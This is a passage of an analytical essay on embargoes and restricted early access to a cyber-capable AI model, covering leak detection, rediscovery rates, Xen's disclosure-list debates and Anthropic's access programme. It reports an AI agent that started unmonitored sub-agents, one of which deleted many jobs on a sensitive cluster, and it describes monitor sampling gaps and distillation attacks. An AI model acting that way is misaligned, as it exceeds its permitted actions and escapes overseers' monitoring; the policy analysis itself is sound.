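Counting days has its faults as a measure of harm. A thief who knows what to attack may get the most valuable results in the first hours, in which case cutting detection from 14 days to one prevents much less than thirteen-fourteenths of the damage. The average can also mislead. If a developer finds nine intrusions within a day each and misses a tenth for 131 days, the average is still 14 days, and nearly all the illicit use comes from the intruder who was good at hiding. The forum group, which reportedly avoided suspicious tasks, was that kind of intruder. (It also did less harm by behaving that way, if the account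 is true. A thief who must look innocent can't make full use of the tool.)

### What the records can miss

A developer can detect misuse only in traffic that it records and examines. The security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reproduces the rates at which Anthropic's monitors examined different kinds of internal traffic. One monitor examined 25% of the consequential actions taken through common coding tools, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic in which a model used tools. At a rate of 0.2%, somebody who makes 100 harmful requests has an 18% chance of having at least one examined. At 25%, somebody who makes ten has a 94% chance. The monitor must also recognise the request as harmful. These rates are for Anthropic's own use of its models, so they don't measure how closely it watches members of an access programme.

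According to the blog post, the low sampling rates are the most important finding in the risk report, because the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of risk all happened in the traffic sampled at 0.2%. The post also describes an employee giving an AI agent an open-ended task, which led the agent to start other agents that were not monitored. One of them deleted a large number of jobs on a sensitive computer cluster. Anthropic found out because the jobs were gone. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this.

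Records can also fail without anyone noticing. For the eleven months in which the 50,000 vendor workers used Anthropic's models, a setting intended for internal use switched off both the filters against biological weapons and the log of what they would have caught. When Anthropic discovered the gap, it had another model read through the stored conversations. Staff then read 62 that looked suspicious and didn't come from deliberate safety tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic could do this only because it still had the conversations. It also concluded that other undiscovered gaps of this kind were now more likely.

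Anthropic is moving towards storing conversations with its most capable models for 30 days, because an attack may consist of many requests that each look harmless. The company says it has seen criminals use a stolen key to attack the customer who owned it, and that it caught several such attacks only by comparing requests over time. A customer who refuses storage for privacy reasons may therefore be harder to protect. Stored requests can help end this kind of leak sooner, but they can also contain details of members' unfixed flaws, which makes them worth stealing.

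### Leaks that closing an account cannot repair

Detection time matters much less when the thief steals something usable without the developer, such as a member's list of unfixed flaws. If each of 200 members has a 1% chance per year of having its list stolen, thieves obtain two lists a year on average, and the embargo formula applies unchanged.

In October 2026, researchers at Cathedral used an AI agent to find a way into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours, according to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026). Anthropic's monitoring detected some of the activity before the researchers reported it, and the company closed the access the same day. By then the researchers had seen meeting notes, job offers and pay details, but they did not reach model weights or customer conversations.

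Someone with temporary access to a restricted model may also copy some of its skill into another model, which they would still have after their account was closed. They could do this by distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if the attacker collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and they bring a real improvement in areas such as hacking. Collecting 10,000 transcripts in 14 days would take about one every two minutes, which a program could easily manage.

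Anthropic's main defence is to make the transcripts less useful for training other models. It shows users a summary of the model's reasoning, and a smaller model shortens and rewords much of what the main model writes between its actions. Test models that Anthropic trained on the altered transcripts gained clearly less skill in coding and cyberattacks, but results for biology were mixed. Anthropic described the defences as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get round them, and at the time they covered only Fable 5, the public model.

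Theft of the weights is the worst case, because the thief gets the whole model. Anthropic says its protections aim to stop criminal groups, activists and corporate spies. They don't extend to sophisticated insiders, or to governments that attack with several unknown flaws at once, and Anthropic believes no leading AI developer can yet withstand those. Two people must approve any access to the weights, and a limit on how fast data can leave the system gives defenders a chance to notice a theft before the copy is complete. If the weights filled a terabyte and the connection allowed five megabytes a second, copying them would take more than two days.

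### Rules for keeping secrets and rules for guarding access

People who run embargoes can limit how many members they tell and try to choose members who won't leak. The usual rule is to tell only those who need to know, and only when they need to. MAPP follows this rule by telling members in three waves, because a member that hears one day before the patch has less time to leak than one that hears two weeks before. CERT/CC may also leave out a vendor it can't trust to cooperate. The Meltdown embargo went too far, and people who had to write fixes heard too late.

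Sanctions are meant to make members more careful. Microsoft expelled DPTech, and Linux developers exclude anyone who breaks their rules for handling hardware flaws. CERT/CC recommends against punishing suspected leakers, but leaves everyone free to choose whom to work with in future. Its view makes sense if most leaks are accidents, since people who fear punishment may hide a mistake that others urgently need to hear about. Expulsion also requires an identified culprit who belongs to the group. DPTech's case left unusually clear traces, but the SharePoint inquiry produced no named offender, and _SiCk was never a member.

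An AI developer can use all these rules and also shorten how long a leak lasts. In the 28-day calculation, identity checks and secure logins lower the 1%, because they make it harder to join under a false name or take over an account. Logs, monitoring and keys that expire lower the 14 days. Under Anthropic's seven-day limit for Defense Access, a thief who steals a key at a random moment can use it for three and a half days on average and never for more than seven. The expected 28 days would fall to seven, even if the developer never noticed a theft.

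That holds only if the thief has the key and nothing else. Someone who works for a supplier or controls a member's computer can often take the next key too. The April incident came from inside the supply chain, where the rules for members didn't apply, so the developer would have to put its contractors under similar rules to benefit from them.

Better protection of accounts may also push determined attackers towards stealing the weights. Anthropic expects this in its risk report, because stricter customer checks and defences against distillation make the easier routes harder to use. A developer that protects its accounts well but its weights poorly could have fewer leaks, but irreversible ones.

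## Independent rediscovery: how a head start ends without a leak

A group that keeps a flaw secret can still lose its head start through rediscovery, which is when an outsider finds the flaw without direct or indirect help from the people who already know about it. Choosing members carefully and punishing those who talk don't prevent this, because the flaw is still in the software for others to find.

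To outsiders, independent rediscovery can look like a leak. In 2025, SharePoint was attacked the day before Microsoft released its patch, and either a leak or rediscovery could have explained the timing.

In 2009 at least six parties independently found the same flaw in Windows, according to jericho.blog. They included researchers at Adobe, the security firms Fortinet and NGS Software, and CERT/CC. The true number may be higher, since anyone who used the flaw to break into computers had no reason to tell Microsoft.

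Researchers could have found Spectre at any time in about two decades, yet several found it separately within a few months of each other. Paul Kocher, one of them, called this "a crazy coincidence", as Digital Guardian's *Sometimes Things Actually Do Work* reports. The timing may be less surprising than it sounds, because researchers read the same papers and use the same tools, so a flaw that was out of everyone's reach can come within reach of several people at once. They also notice when a colleague finds something in a particular program, and look there themselves.

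### Two measurements from 2017

Ablon's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation study, measures rediscovery in a set of 207 flaws that a private group had collected, with their exploits, between 2002 and 2016. The set stood in for what a government's hackers might keep. The researchers divided the period into equal intervals. At the end of each one, they counted and removed the flaws that somebody else had found and published, then carried the rest forward along with any new ones. The median share removed was 5.7% for one-year intervals and 0.87% for 90-day intervals. Over the whole 14 years, the share was 40%.

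In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) studied 2,679 flaws, nearly all serious, reported to the makers of four open-source products. They counted a rediscovery when a second party reported the same flaw before it became public. This happened to 12.7% of the flaws overall, with rates of 3.5% in OpenSSL, 10.8% in the Chrome browser, 14% in Firefox and 21.9% in Android. The paper's first version gave 15 to 20% for Chrome, Firefox and Android, according to The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought*. They later lowered the Chrome and Firefox figures, partly because Google's automatic testing system had filed some of the Chrome duplicates itself.

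The results are so far apart because the two teams studied different flaws. RAND's came from a group that wanted working attacks, and more than half were in closed-source products. The other team's flaws came from popular open-source programs whose makers pay for reports, so they included many that were easy to find.

Both studies also missed some rediscoveries. RAND counted only flaws that became public, so it missed any that a rival spy agency found and kept secret. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* also says that RAND's sample was small and may not have been typical. Herr and colleagues could count only people who reported what they found, and the records were patchy. For example, two teams found Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's own page credits only one. Neither study measured how often criminals find a flaw that someone else is keeping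 secret.

RAND's own data also give a higher rate of about 17% a year, based on Ablon's estimate that a quarter of newly found flaws become public within 1.51 years. The 5.7% figure is lower partly because it is a median, and probably also because hard-to-find flaws accumulate in the collection as the easy ones drop out.

The higher rates are the better guide for embargoes, because an embargoed flaw has recently been found and reported, like those in the Chrome and Android records, and hasn't already survived for years in a private collection.

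### From a yearly rate to an embargo

Let *r* be the chance that somebody else finds a particular flaw within a year. If that chance stays the same from year to year, the flaw remains unique to its finder for *T* years with probability (1 − *r*)^*T*. The chance that it stays unique for less than *T* years is therefore

1 − (1 − *r*)^*T*.

A 90-day embargo lasts 90/365 of a year, so *T* is about 0.247. The table compares the formula's results with what the two teams measured over a period of about the same length.

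| Flaws | Yearly rate | Formula, 90 days | Measured, about 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's private collection | 5.7% | 1.4% | 0.87% |
| Chrome | 10.8% | 2.8% | 9.5% |
| Android | 21.9% | 5.9% | 20.2% |

For Chrome and Android, the formula gives less than a third of the measured risk. It treats all flaws as equally hard to find, whereas in practice people find the easy ones again within weeks and may not find the hard ones for years. In both products, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within about a month of the first report. (The records exaggerate this pattern somewhat, because people stop reporting a flaw once a patch is out. The true yearly rates are probably higher than the table's.)

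According to the formula, a 30-day embargo carries about a third of the collision risk of a 90-day one, but in the Android data it carries about two-thirds (13.9% against 20.2%). Anthropic's new 30-day deadline for serious flaws will therefore prevent fewer collisions than the cut from 90 days suggests.

The choice of rate also makes a large difference when there are many flaws. In November, Anthropic knew of no patch for almost 4,500 open-source reports. If all of them describe real flaws that stay unpatched for three months, outsiders would find about 40 of those flaws at RAND's rate and about 900 at Android's.

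### More searchers with similar tools

AI could raise the rate of rediscovery by increasing the number of people who look for flaws. Suppose that current tools can find 1,000 flaws in a program, and that each user finds 20 of them at random. If one user has found a flaw, the chance that a second user has also found it is 2%. With five other users searching, the chance that at least one has found it is 10%, and with 50 it is 64%. The overlap is larger if the tools all tend to look in the same places first.

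More people are now searching for flaws. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI in vulnerability research, counted 10,326 different people and organisations credited with finding flaws in the first ten months of 2026, up from 3,987 a year earlier. Most of the credits went to finders who had never been credited before.

In the spring, maintainers began to notice different people reporting the same bugs. Kernel maintainer Willy Tarreau, quoted in Willison (2026), said that the Linux kernel's security list had gone from two or three reports a week to between five and ten a day. Most were now correct, he said, and duplicates, "something that never happened before", now arrived every day. Lang (2026), who works on cryptography at Red Hat, reported that separate groups using AI were finding the same flaws during the embargo period. Greg Kroah-Hartman, another kernel maintainer,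 replied that on the kernel, duplicates arrived within the few days it took to merge a fix.

The kernel's maintainers have since made this a rule. *Security bugs*, in the Linux kernel documentation, tells anyone who finds a bug with AI help to treat it as public, because several researchers tend to find such bugs at once, "often on the same day". Linus Torvalds wrote that "AI detected bugs are pretty much by definition not secret", in a message quoted by Tom's Hardware in *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing list almost entirely unmanageable*.

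That is a stronger claim than the available figures support. The closest thing to a measured rate is an estimate by Douglas Bagnall, who works on the file-sharing software Samba. In the email discussion that Lang and Kroah-Hartman took part in, Bagnall estimated that "maybe a third" of valid security bugs were reported more than once. That is well above the Chrome and Android rates, but it is one person's impression of one project. The bug bounty company Bugcrowd had also told Herr and colleagues of a similar rate, 28.1% for its second most serious class of flaws, before AI tools were common. The kernel list is better evidence of a change, since the same people watched it before and after.

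The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, describes a related effect in *curl on OSS-Scanner*. Whenever the project announces fixes, an "army" of researchers uses AI models to search for similar mistakes nearby. Publishing a flaw therefore makes unpublished flaws near it easier to find, including any still under embargo.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns people who report the flaws they find, but one case suggests that attackers sometimes find embargoed flaws too. In October 2026 three parties reported the same flaw in PHP, a language that many websites use, within six weeks, and attempts to exploit it began before the embargo ended. The overall record shows no increase in such rediscovery by attackers so far. Lbath and colleagues looked at flaws that the US agency CISA had listed as exploited within 90 days of their publication. In every year from 2022 to 2026,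 between 24 and 30% of these were on CISA's list by the day of publication. If attackers were rediscovering many more secret flaws, that share should have risen. However, the 2026 figures cover only flaws published up to mid-July, before the strongest open models came out, and CISA can list only attacks that somebody has noticed.

### Can a small model find what Mythos Preview found?

If cheap models could already find the flaws that Anthropic was sharing only with its partners, the partners had little head start to protect. AISLE, a security company, tested this in April by giving small models the vulnerable code from two of Anthropic's showcase discoveries.

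The first was a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, which copied part of an incoming message into a 128-byte space without checking that it would fit. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports that all eight models spotted it, the cheapest of which cost 11 cents per million tokens. The second was a subtler, 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a related system, where certain comparisons between very large numbers gave contradictory results. Only one of the eight models worked out the full chain of errors. Another, which had assessed the FreeBSD flaw perfectly, described the OpenBSD code as "robust to such scenarios".

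The test's main limit, which Fort acknowledges, is that AISLE picked out the faulty function and explained what it did before asking about it. AISLE also sells a system that works with many companies' models, so it has a commercial interest in concluding that the system matters more than the model.

A reader then raised a stronger objection by showing that one of the models still reported a flaw in the FreeBSD function after the flaw had been fixed. AISLE reran the test with six models, three times each, on both the flawed and the fixed code. All six found the real flaw every time, but only one consistently recognised the fixed code as safe. Three called it faulty in every run, and a model that calls all code faulty would pass any test that contains only faulty code.

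David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, made the task harder. They took six flaws linked to Mythos and gave each model the whole file, up to 4,461 lines long, without saying where in it to look. Each model had three attempts at each flaw. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 5 of its 18 attempts, Claude Opus 4.7 in one, and the open model Kimi K2 in none. (The identifier listed for the Claude model carries a date in May 2025, so that result may really belong to an older version.)

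Both tests included Kimi K2. It found the FreeBSD flaw every time AISLE gave it the function, but never when David and Gervais gave it the files. It also proposed more candidate flaws than either of the other models. It could explain the flaw once it was pointed to the right place, but it couldn't distinguish the flaw from other suspicious-looking code. The limits on each attempt, including 15 minutes for the search, may have contributed to the failures. Anthropic, by contrast, had run many searches in parallel and checked the results.

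AISLE replied to this kind of criticism with a tool that has small models work through an entire codebase. AISLE's *System Over Model* reports that the tool repeatedly detected the FreeBSD flaw without anyone selecting the code for it, and also found new flaws that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. So a patient searcher with a cheap model can find some of the same flaws, but will probably have to sort through many false alarms.

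These results also make hints more dangerous. An announcement that names the faulty component gives an attacker much of the help that AISLE gave its models, and a small model may then be able to find the flaw.

### When a rival builds the same capability

A restricted model is, in effect, rediscovered when another developer trains a model that can do the same things. This can happen even if no outsider gets into a member's account. Anthropic attributed its model's skill at attacks to general progress in coding and reasoning, which every large developer is working on. Independence is harder to establish for a model than for a flaw, because a rival may have trained its model partly on another model's answers, which would count as a leak.

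On 2 June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it expected many other companies to have models of Mythos's class within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. The research group Epoch AI, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, but found its practical advantage in finding them unclear. If the trend continued, other models would match its exploit-writing around November 2026.

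The first of them came sooner. In July, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face found and exploited unknown flaws without human direction. GLM 5.3, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, came out in August, only four months after Mythos Preview. In Anthropic's own comparison on flaws in browser engines, GLM 5.3 produced a complete exploit in 12% of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 14%. Lbath and colleagues treat these rates as indistinguishable. GLM 5.3 also built attacks on six releases of Firefox using only what was public when each release came out.

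Anthropic's forecast isn't wrong yet, since it was about many companies and has until June 2027 to come true. But the number of companies was never a good measure of the danger, because a single model that anyone can download gives the capability to every attacker with the hardware to run it.

A model that matches Mythos Preview on one test may still trail it on others, and other estimates of the gap vary. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation placed GLM 5.3 about four months behind the best American models. Lbath and colleagues found that open-weight models matched the scores of closed ones about eight months later across twelve security benchmarks, and they cite estimates of four to seven months from Epoch AI and the UK's AI Security Institute.

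The gap is widest when a model has to search for flaws without being told where to look. In November *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) compared how well seven models found bugs in the core of Windows without its source code. OpenAI's Sol found 116 different bugs, Anthropic's Opus 56 and xAI's Grok 25, while three open-weight models found between 13 and 19 each. But the open models were cheap. DeepSeek's found 19 bugs at about $11 each, compared with roughly $37 each for Sol. An attacker who needs only one exploitable bug may care more about the cost per bug than the number found.

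Mythos Preview's lead may have lasted in code that experts had already examined for years. By early November, Lbath and colleagues had found no public or open-weight system that matched its accuracy on such code. It never had much of a lead in ordinary code, because other AI agents had been finding flaws there unaided, with accuracy comparable to an expert's, since August 2025.

A developer can renew members' lead by giving them a newer model, as both Anthropic and OpenAI have done. This keeps members some months ahead of the public, but outsiders can still find the flaws that the older model found once they have a model as good as that one. The rediscovery rate *r* therefore jumps whenever a comparable model becomes available, rather than staying constant.

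When GLM 5.3 came out in August, most of the flaws Anthropic had reported to open-source projects were probably still unpatched. Nobody has published how many of them an open model can find. If an open model can find one in ten of those that still had no known patch in November, and the reports are correct, defenders' head start on about 450 flaws ended before the flaws were patched.

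## Who gets early access and who is left out

A head start protects only the people who receive it and those they choose to help. The usual principle in embargoes is to first tell those who can fix the flaw. In Senate testimony, Manion applied this principle by sorting recipients into three rings. The first is the original makers of the faulty component, which for Meltdown were Intel, AMD and Arm. The second is mostly the downstream vendors that build on the component, plus any original maker that publishes too quickly to keep a long embargo. The third, which coordinators seldom need, is organisations that run the software without making it, including large cloud services, operators of critical infrastructure, and the companies that keep the internet working so that patches can reach people.

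By this principle, a hospital is told last or not at all. It can't repair its records system, so telling it early would risk a leak without producing a patch. But the hospital's patients bear much of the harm if the flaw is exploited. Manion also wrote that operators of safety-critical systems shouldn't install updates without significant testing, which they aren't given time to do. He called fairness in disclosure "desirable but difficult to achieve".

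Cloud companies are harder to classify because many are both vendor and operator, adapting the software they run and installing it on their own machines. Those told about a vulnerability early can protect their customers early, while smaller competitors who aren't told cannot. Xen's developers argued about this in public for several years.

### Xen's 300,000-guest rule

Xen is an open-source hypervisor, a program that divides one physical computer into several virtual ones, called guests. Cloud companies use it to keep their customers apart, so a flaw in Xen may let one customer reach another's data.

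Ian Jackson's *xen.org security problem response process*, from July 2011, proposed rules for a pre-disclosure list, Xen's name for an embargo list. Members would normally get the details and patches a working week before the public. The list was for large hosting companies, large organisations that used Xen themselves, and suppliers of widely used software that included it. As a rule of thumb, "large" meant at least 300,000 guest virtual machines, though the security team could consider other established organisations case by case.

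The following spring, a cloud company asked to be told about embargoed flaws but seemed too small to qualify. After that embargo ended, Jackson (2012) opened the size limit to public debate in *Security vulnerability process, and CVE-2012-0217*. Jackson also raised the more basic question of whether the embargo was only for preparing patched software, or whether members that ran Xen could install the patches on their own machines before the flaw was public.

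Thomas Goirand, who worked on the Debian version of Linux and ran a small Xen hosting company, called the size limit "quite anti competitive". He said a small host outside the list could "be hacked and die, while the big ones are safe".

George Dunlap (2012), a Xen developer at Citrix, thought the members' interests were part of the problem. A longer embargo gives members more time to prepare, while everyone else stays exposed without knowing it. Members who have a say in the schedule will find it easy to vote for their own convenience, and one had just lobbied successfully for a delay. Dunlap added that such an arrangement favours large, established companies over small ones and that many countries might consider it illegal.

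Dunlap's solution was to admit every company that supplied Xen software and none that only ran it. He argued that there were few enough suppliers to include them all, and that they would want a short embargo because their customers couldn't get the fix until it ended. Ian Campbell, another Xen developer, wasn't convinced that suppliers would want a short embargo, because one with a slow testing department might want a delay as much as anyone.

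Separating suppliers from operators is also awkward when one person is both. Dunlap advised Goirand to prepare the patch as a Debian developer but not install it at the hosting company until the embargo ended. Campbell asked how anyone could check, apart from noticing a suspicious wave of restarts. Joanna Rutkowska (2012) argued similarly in *Security discussion* that it is easy to catch a company that releases a patched program early, but not one that quietly patches its own machines, because nobody was going to test Amazon's cloud by attacking it.

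### Short list, long list or no list

eWeek's *How Xen Manages Security Disclosure* describes the traditional view that an embargo list should be as small as possible. Alan Cox, a longtime Linux developer, explained in the 2012 debate why the Linux developers had refused to admit operators years earlier. Companies grow and shrink, so any size limit means constantly adding and removing members. More members mean more leaks. The rules would also have to survive a lawsuit from a large company that had been turned away, or from one that wanted cheap publicity against its rivals.

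Rutkowska worried that an interested organisation could easily approach a developer on the list and offer a seven-figure bribe for details of an unfixed flaw, and that many developers might accept.

Cox acknowledged that a short list has drawbacks. A company that isn't on the list has little reason to report a flaw to it, because rivals on the list would benefit first. The company might instead fix its own systems and then publish the flaw without warning. Cox expected small companies to find most of the flaws, so excluding them could mean that fewer flaws are reported to the list. Even the short list of 2012 leaked. During the extended embargo, outsiders began writing to the security team to say they had heard something was wrong.

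Matt Wilson of Amazon argued for including large operators. Wilson wanted to minimise the time that everyone who depended on Xen was at risk, including cloud companies' customers and those customers' own users. Coordinating only with software suppliers would leave many of them exposed when the flaw became public. Amazon also had as much work to do to adapt and test a fix as a company that sold Linux.

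Campbell came to prefer having no list. The security team would work on a fix with only the people it needed, then tell everyone at once, which Campbell considered the only "properly fair" method. This method would also end the arguments over who could join and how to punish cheats.

Dunlap suggested judging these options by multiplying each day's chance of an attack by the number of people exposed, then adding up the results. For illustration, suppose a fix is ready, and attackers have a 0.1% chance per day of exploiting the flaw while it is secret and a 2% chance per day once it is public. Suppose also that operators need two days to install the fix after it is published.

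If Xen publishes immediately, every operator faces a risk of about 4%. If Xen instead tells members 14 days early, and they finish installing the fix on the last day, the results differ:

| | Risk during the embargo | Risk after publication | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No embargo list, everyone | None | 4% | 4% |
| Embargo list, members | 1.4% | None | 1.4% |
| Embargo list, outsiders | 1.4% | 4% | 5.4% |

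The embargo lowers the average risk only if members run more than 35% of all guests. This supports a minimum size for members, because a dozen large companies might reach 35% when a hundred small ones would not. But outsiders are worse off than with no embargo, however large the members' share. Dunlap believed that outsiders ran a large majority of Xen guests. If that majority was over 65%, the embargo would not have lowered even the average risk.

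The calculation understates the benefit of embargoes because it assumes that everyone can install Xen's own fix. Many people have to wait for a vendor to adapt the fix, so they benefit if the vendor learns of the vulnerability early, even though they are not told.

Dunlap also suggested a list open to any company that could prove it existed. Attackers would certainly join, so members might get only a week or two of warning, but nobody could complain of being shut out. Jan Beulich, a Xen developer at SUSE, pointed out that companies that sell Linux would have to publish a fix's source code along with the fix, so they couldn't deliver it to customers early without revealing the flaw.

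### Opening the list

Xen eventually kept its pre-disclosure list but dropped the size limit for most applicants. During the discussion, Jackson (2012), in *Make all public hosting providers eligible for the pre-disclosure list*, noted that many small Linux distributions had no reliable count of their users. A limit based on user numbers would therefore have excluded some projects only because they lacked that count.

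Xen Project's *Security vulnerability process (draft)* (2013) replaced the size requirement with a test of whether a service was "genuine". A hosting company qualified for early access if people were buying its services. A free software project with two or three developers, each working three or four hours a week, would very likely qualify, while a single developer working a few hours a month probably wouldn't. Organisations that used Xen only internally still needed about 300,000 virtual machines. Xen Project reported that its senior developers approved the change unanimously.

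The draft's membership list had 13 entries, including Amazon, Oracle, Rackspace and Xen's security team. Small hosts were slow to join them. The change log in Xen Project's *Xen Security Problem Response Process* records only one new member between the opening in May 2013 and late September 2014, after which 27 companies joined in six days.

The cause was almost certainly a flaw called XSA-108. Amazon and other cloud companies had to restart large numbers of machines to fix it, and the restarts made the news while the flaw was still secret. Xen Project's *Security policy ambiguities* (2014) reports that the security team had to hurriedly set up a system for tracking applications. The late arrivals included SoftLayer, a large host owned by IBM. Many of these companies had probably been eligible for more than a year but didn't know about the list or didn't think it was worth the trouble.

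The list now has 75 entries, including tiny hosting firms and the Chinese companies Alibaba, Huawei and Qihoo 360. Intel left in 2015, after a review, because the project consults hardware makers only when a flaw concerns them. The list therefore came to include more companies that use Xen and fewer that don't need to know, which is close to Manion's principle.

Opening the list also required a way to judge applications. One developer wanted broad eligibility based on objective criteria. Dunlap (2014) doubted that simple rules could cover every case, but was willing to look at a proposal. The worry about letting the community judge applications was that people might vote against a company they disliked.

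Xen chose strict rules for early access. Since 2015, applicants have had to write to a public mailing list with links to web pages that show what they sell, that it uses Xen, and how outsiders can report flaws to them. The security team cannot accept an incomplete application. It posts its decisions publicly, and a rejected applicant can appeal through the project's governing process.

Another proposal in 2021, from Charles-H. Schulz of the software company Vates, was to admit emergency response teams that advise many other organisations, which would have reached people who were never going to apply. Beulich replied that this made sense only if the teams could pass warnings on before the embargo ended, which would be a much larger change than adding members. The current rules have no category for such teams.

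### Installing a fix during the embargo

XSA-108 also revived the question Jackson had asked in 2012. Some members installed the fix during the embargo, while others believed the rules forbade it and felt cheated. Jackson apologised for the unclear wording and insisted that everybody had acted in good faith. *Security policy ambiguities* (Kurth, 2014) largely supported Jackson's proposals.

Membership is much more valuable when members may install a patch during the embargo, because their customers are then protected before most attackers hear of the flaw. If members may only prepare the patch, they have it ready when the embargo ends, but their customers are exposed until then like everyone else's.

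The risk is that outsiders learn something from the change. They may notice that patched machines run a certain task more slowly, or no longer accept an unusual setting, and look for the flaw there. Dunlap saw four possible rules:

1. Nobody installs the fix early. Every operator must then restart all its machines in a rush on the same day, and has a strong temptation to start sooner.
2. Everybody may install it early. This is simple, but occasionally gives the flaw away.
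3. The security team decides for each flaw.
4. Each operator decides for itself, which Dunlap called "a recipe for disaster".

Dunlap preferred the third. Beulich thought that even experts would struggle to predict what a clever outsider might guess, and the guesses could be wrong. For example, many people wrongly took Amazon's restarts as a sign that XSA-108 let attackers take control of machines.

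The Xen Project adopted the third rule (Xen Project, 2015). The team states in each advisory whether members may install the fix early, and normally allows it. The rule settled the dispute among members, who now all know what the others may do. It put those outside the list at a greater disadvantage, but by then any genuine hosting company could join.

### From 50 partners to 200

Project Glasswing's first 50 or so partners included large companies whose software many others depend on. This was close to Manion's first two rings.

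The 150 organisations added in June 2026 were more varied. According to Anthropic, many were still vendors, including nonprofits that maintain widely used code, and the hardware industry was better represented. But the additions also included utilities and healthcare organisations, which took the programme further into the third ring than an embargo normally goes.

This makes sense because an operator has more to gain from early access to a model than from early notice of a flaw. An operator that hears about one flaw in someone else's product can do little except wait for the patch, but with a model it can search its own code, check how its systems are set up and look for signs of a break-in.

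Anthropic's test for choosing members resembled Xen's original size limit. An organisation qualified only if a successful attack on its code could be catastrophic, and Anthropic estimated that for most members a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. If a developer can admit only 200 organisations, it makes sense to choose the ones that the most people depend on. But a regional hospital or a small software company fails that test, however badly it needs help.

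Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of defenders to need such tools. If the number was 200,000, Glasswing had reached one in a thousand by June. Anthropic would have needed about two centuries to reach the rest at a rate of 150 every eight weeks. It couldn't keep choosing partners by hand, so it planned to expand the Cyber Verification Program, which defenders can apply to join.

### What applicants have to show

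Anthropic asks different applicants to that programme for different evidence. Since October 2026 the main routes have been these:

| Applicant | Evidence | Tier and target wait |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | Government photo ID, possibly a live selfie, and a description of the security work | Defense Access, two days |
| Established testing firm | One of: authority to assign numbers in the public catalogue of flaws, full membership of FIRST, recent credit for finding a catalogued flaw, or a recognised testing accreditation | Red Team Access, two weeks |
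| Smaller testing firm without any of those | All of: a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and a recent contract, test report or client reference | Red Team Access, two weeks |
| Company's own red team | Proof of a security programme, details of the team, confirmation that someone authorises each test in advance, and certificates, published work or a past report | Red Team Access, two weeks |

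Firms must also meet the security requirements for their tier. Reviews are meant to take two weeks but were running late because of high demand. Applicants for an upper tier get access to a lower one while they wait, if they qualify for it.

The rules for testing firms favour a public record more than size. A large firm may have several of the accepted credentials, but a small one needs only one recent credit, in its own name, for finding a flaw. Without that credit, a new firm has to wait a year, and a consultant working alone can't qualify by having two certified testers. The rules will turn away some honest beginners, though Anthropic could fairly answer that a criminal can register a company in an afternoon.

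Individuals cannot join the upper tiers, however good their record. The programme also requires a paid account, and Mythos costs extra on Anthropic's cheapest paid plan. A volunteer who maintains a free program may find these costs harder to meet than the photo ID requirement.

Anthropic's procedure gives applicants less certainty than Xen's. Meeting the listed requirements doesn't guarantee approval. A rejected applicant can try again after seven days, preferably with better evidence. Xen's decisions can be appealed, and they are public, so outsiders can see whether it treats similar companies alike. Publishing every application would be harder for Anthropic, because some describe how a company defends itself, but it could publish how many applicants of each type it accepts and how long they wait.

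Anthropic (2026) told one applicant in September that it would continue to block requests such as ransomware development, even from approved members. Members who think the model has blocked permitted work can submit a form for a person to review.

### Complaints about exclusion

Security testers complained early, because Anthropic tightened the safeguards on its ordinary models in the same month it launched Glasswing. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content* (2026), a blog post by a security tester, describes running into the new safeguards that April. The writer said that AI agents had made red teams much faster, while the strongest model went only to organisations "hand-selected by Anthropic". These testers missed out on the new model and also lost some of the help they already had.

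The security firm Secure ISS published an article that spring subtitled "Only Fifty Companies Hold the Keys". The firm later joined the Cyber Verification Program and described membership as a practical way to find out what the model could and couldn't do. This is some evidence that the wider programme addressed the complaint about limited access, at least for a firm with the staff to apply.

Admission may also give members a commercial advantage. According to Futurum's *Ridge Security’s Entry into Anthropic’s Cyber Verification Program*, it is beginning to help security companies win customers. Ridge Security, which sells automated security testing, can tell buyers that a leading AI developer has vetted it, while an equally good rival whose application is still pending cannot.

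This is a version of Goirand's complaint, but the harm is different. A host outside Xen's list was exposed to a particular flaw that its rivals had already fixed. A testing firm outside Anthropic's programme has a worse tool and a weaker sales pitch, but it can apply to OpenAI or use an open model. So the competition argument is weaker against a model programme, as long as outsiders have a good alternative. It was strongest between April and August 2026, when no open model could match Mythos Preview at writing exploits.

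Cox predicted that companies excluded from an embargo list would set up their own lists or publish without warning. Defenders excluded from an access programme can similarly turn to open models, which have no developer watching for misuse. If a programme excludes too many honest users, its records won't cover them and will be less useful for spotting dishonest ones.

Regulators had raised the early ban on sharing findings as a problem for banks. After Anthropic relaxed the ban in May, a partner could tell a bank outside the programme about a flaw in software they both used, but was not required to.

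Hospitals also depend on their suppliers. A hospital with no programmers gains little from searching for flaws in software it cannot change. It would gain more if the maker of its records system had the model and warned the hospital in time to test the patch. The healthcare organisations that joined Glasswing in June can help other hospitals mainly by repairing shared software or passing on what they learn.

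Organisations outside the United States also risk losing access after they receive it, whereas a foreign member removed from an embargo list can keep what it has already learned. The June expansion included some foreign organisations, and Anthropic said it wanted to reach many more. SiliconANGLE cited a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency had also received access. The EU agency lost it within weeks, after the US government's order.

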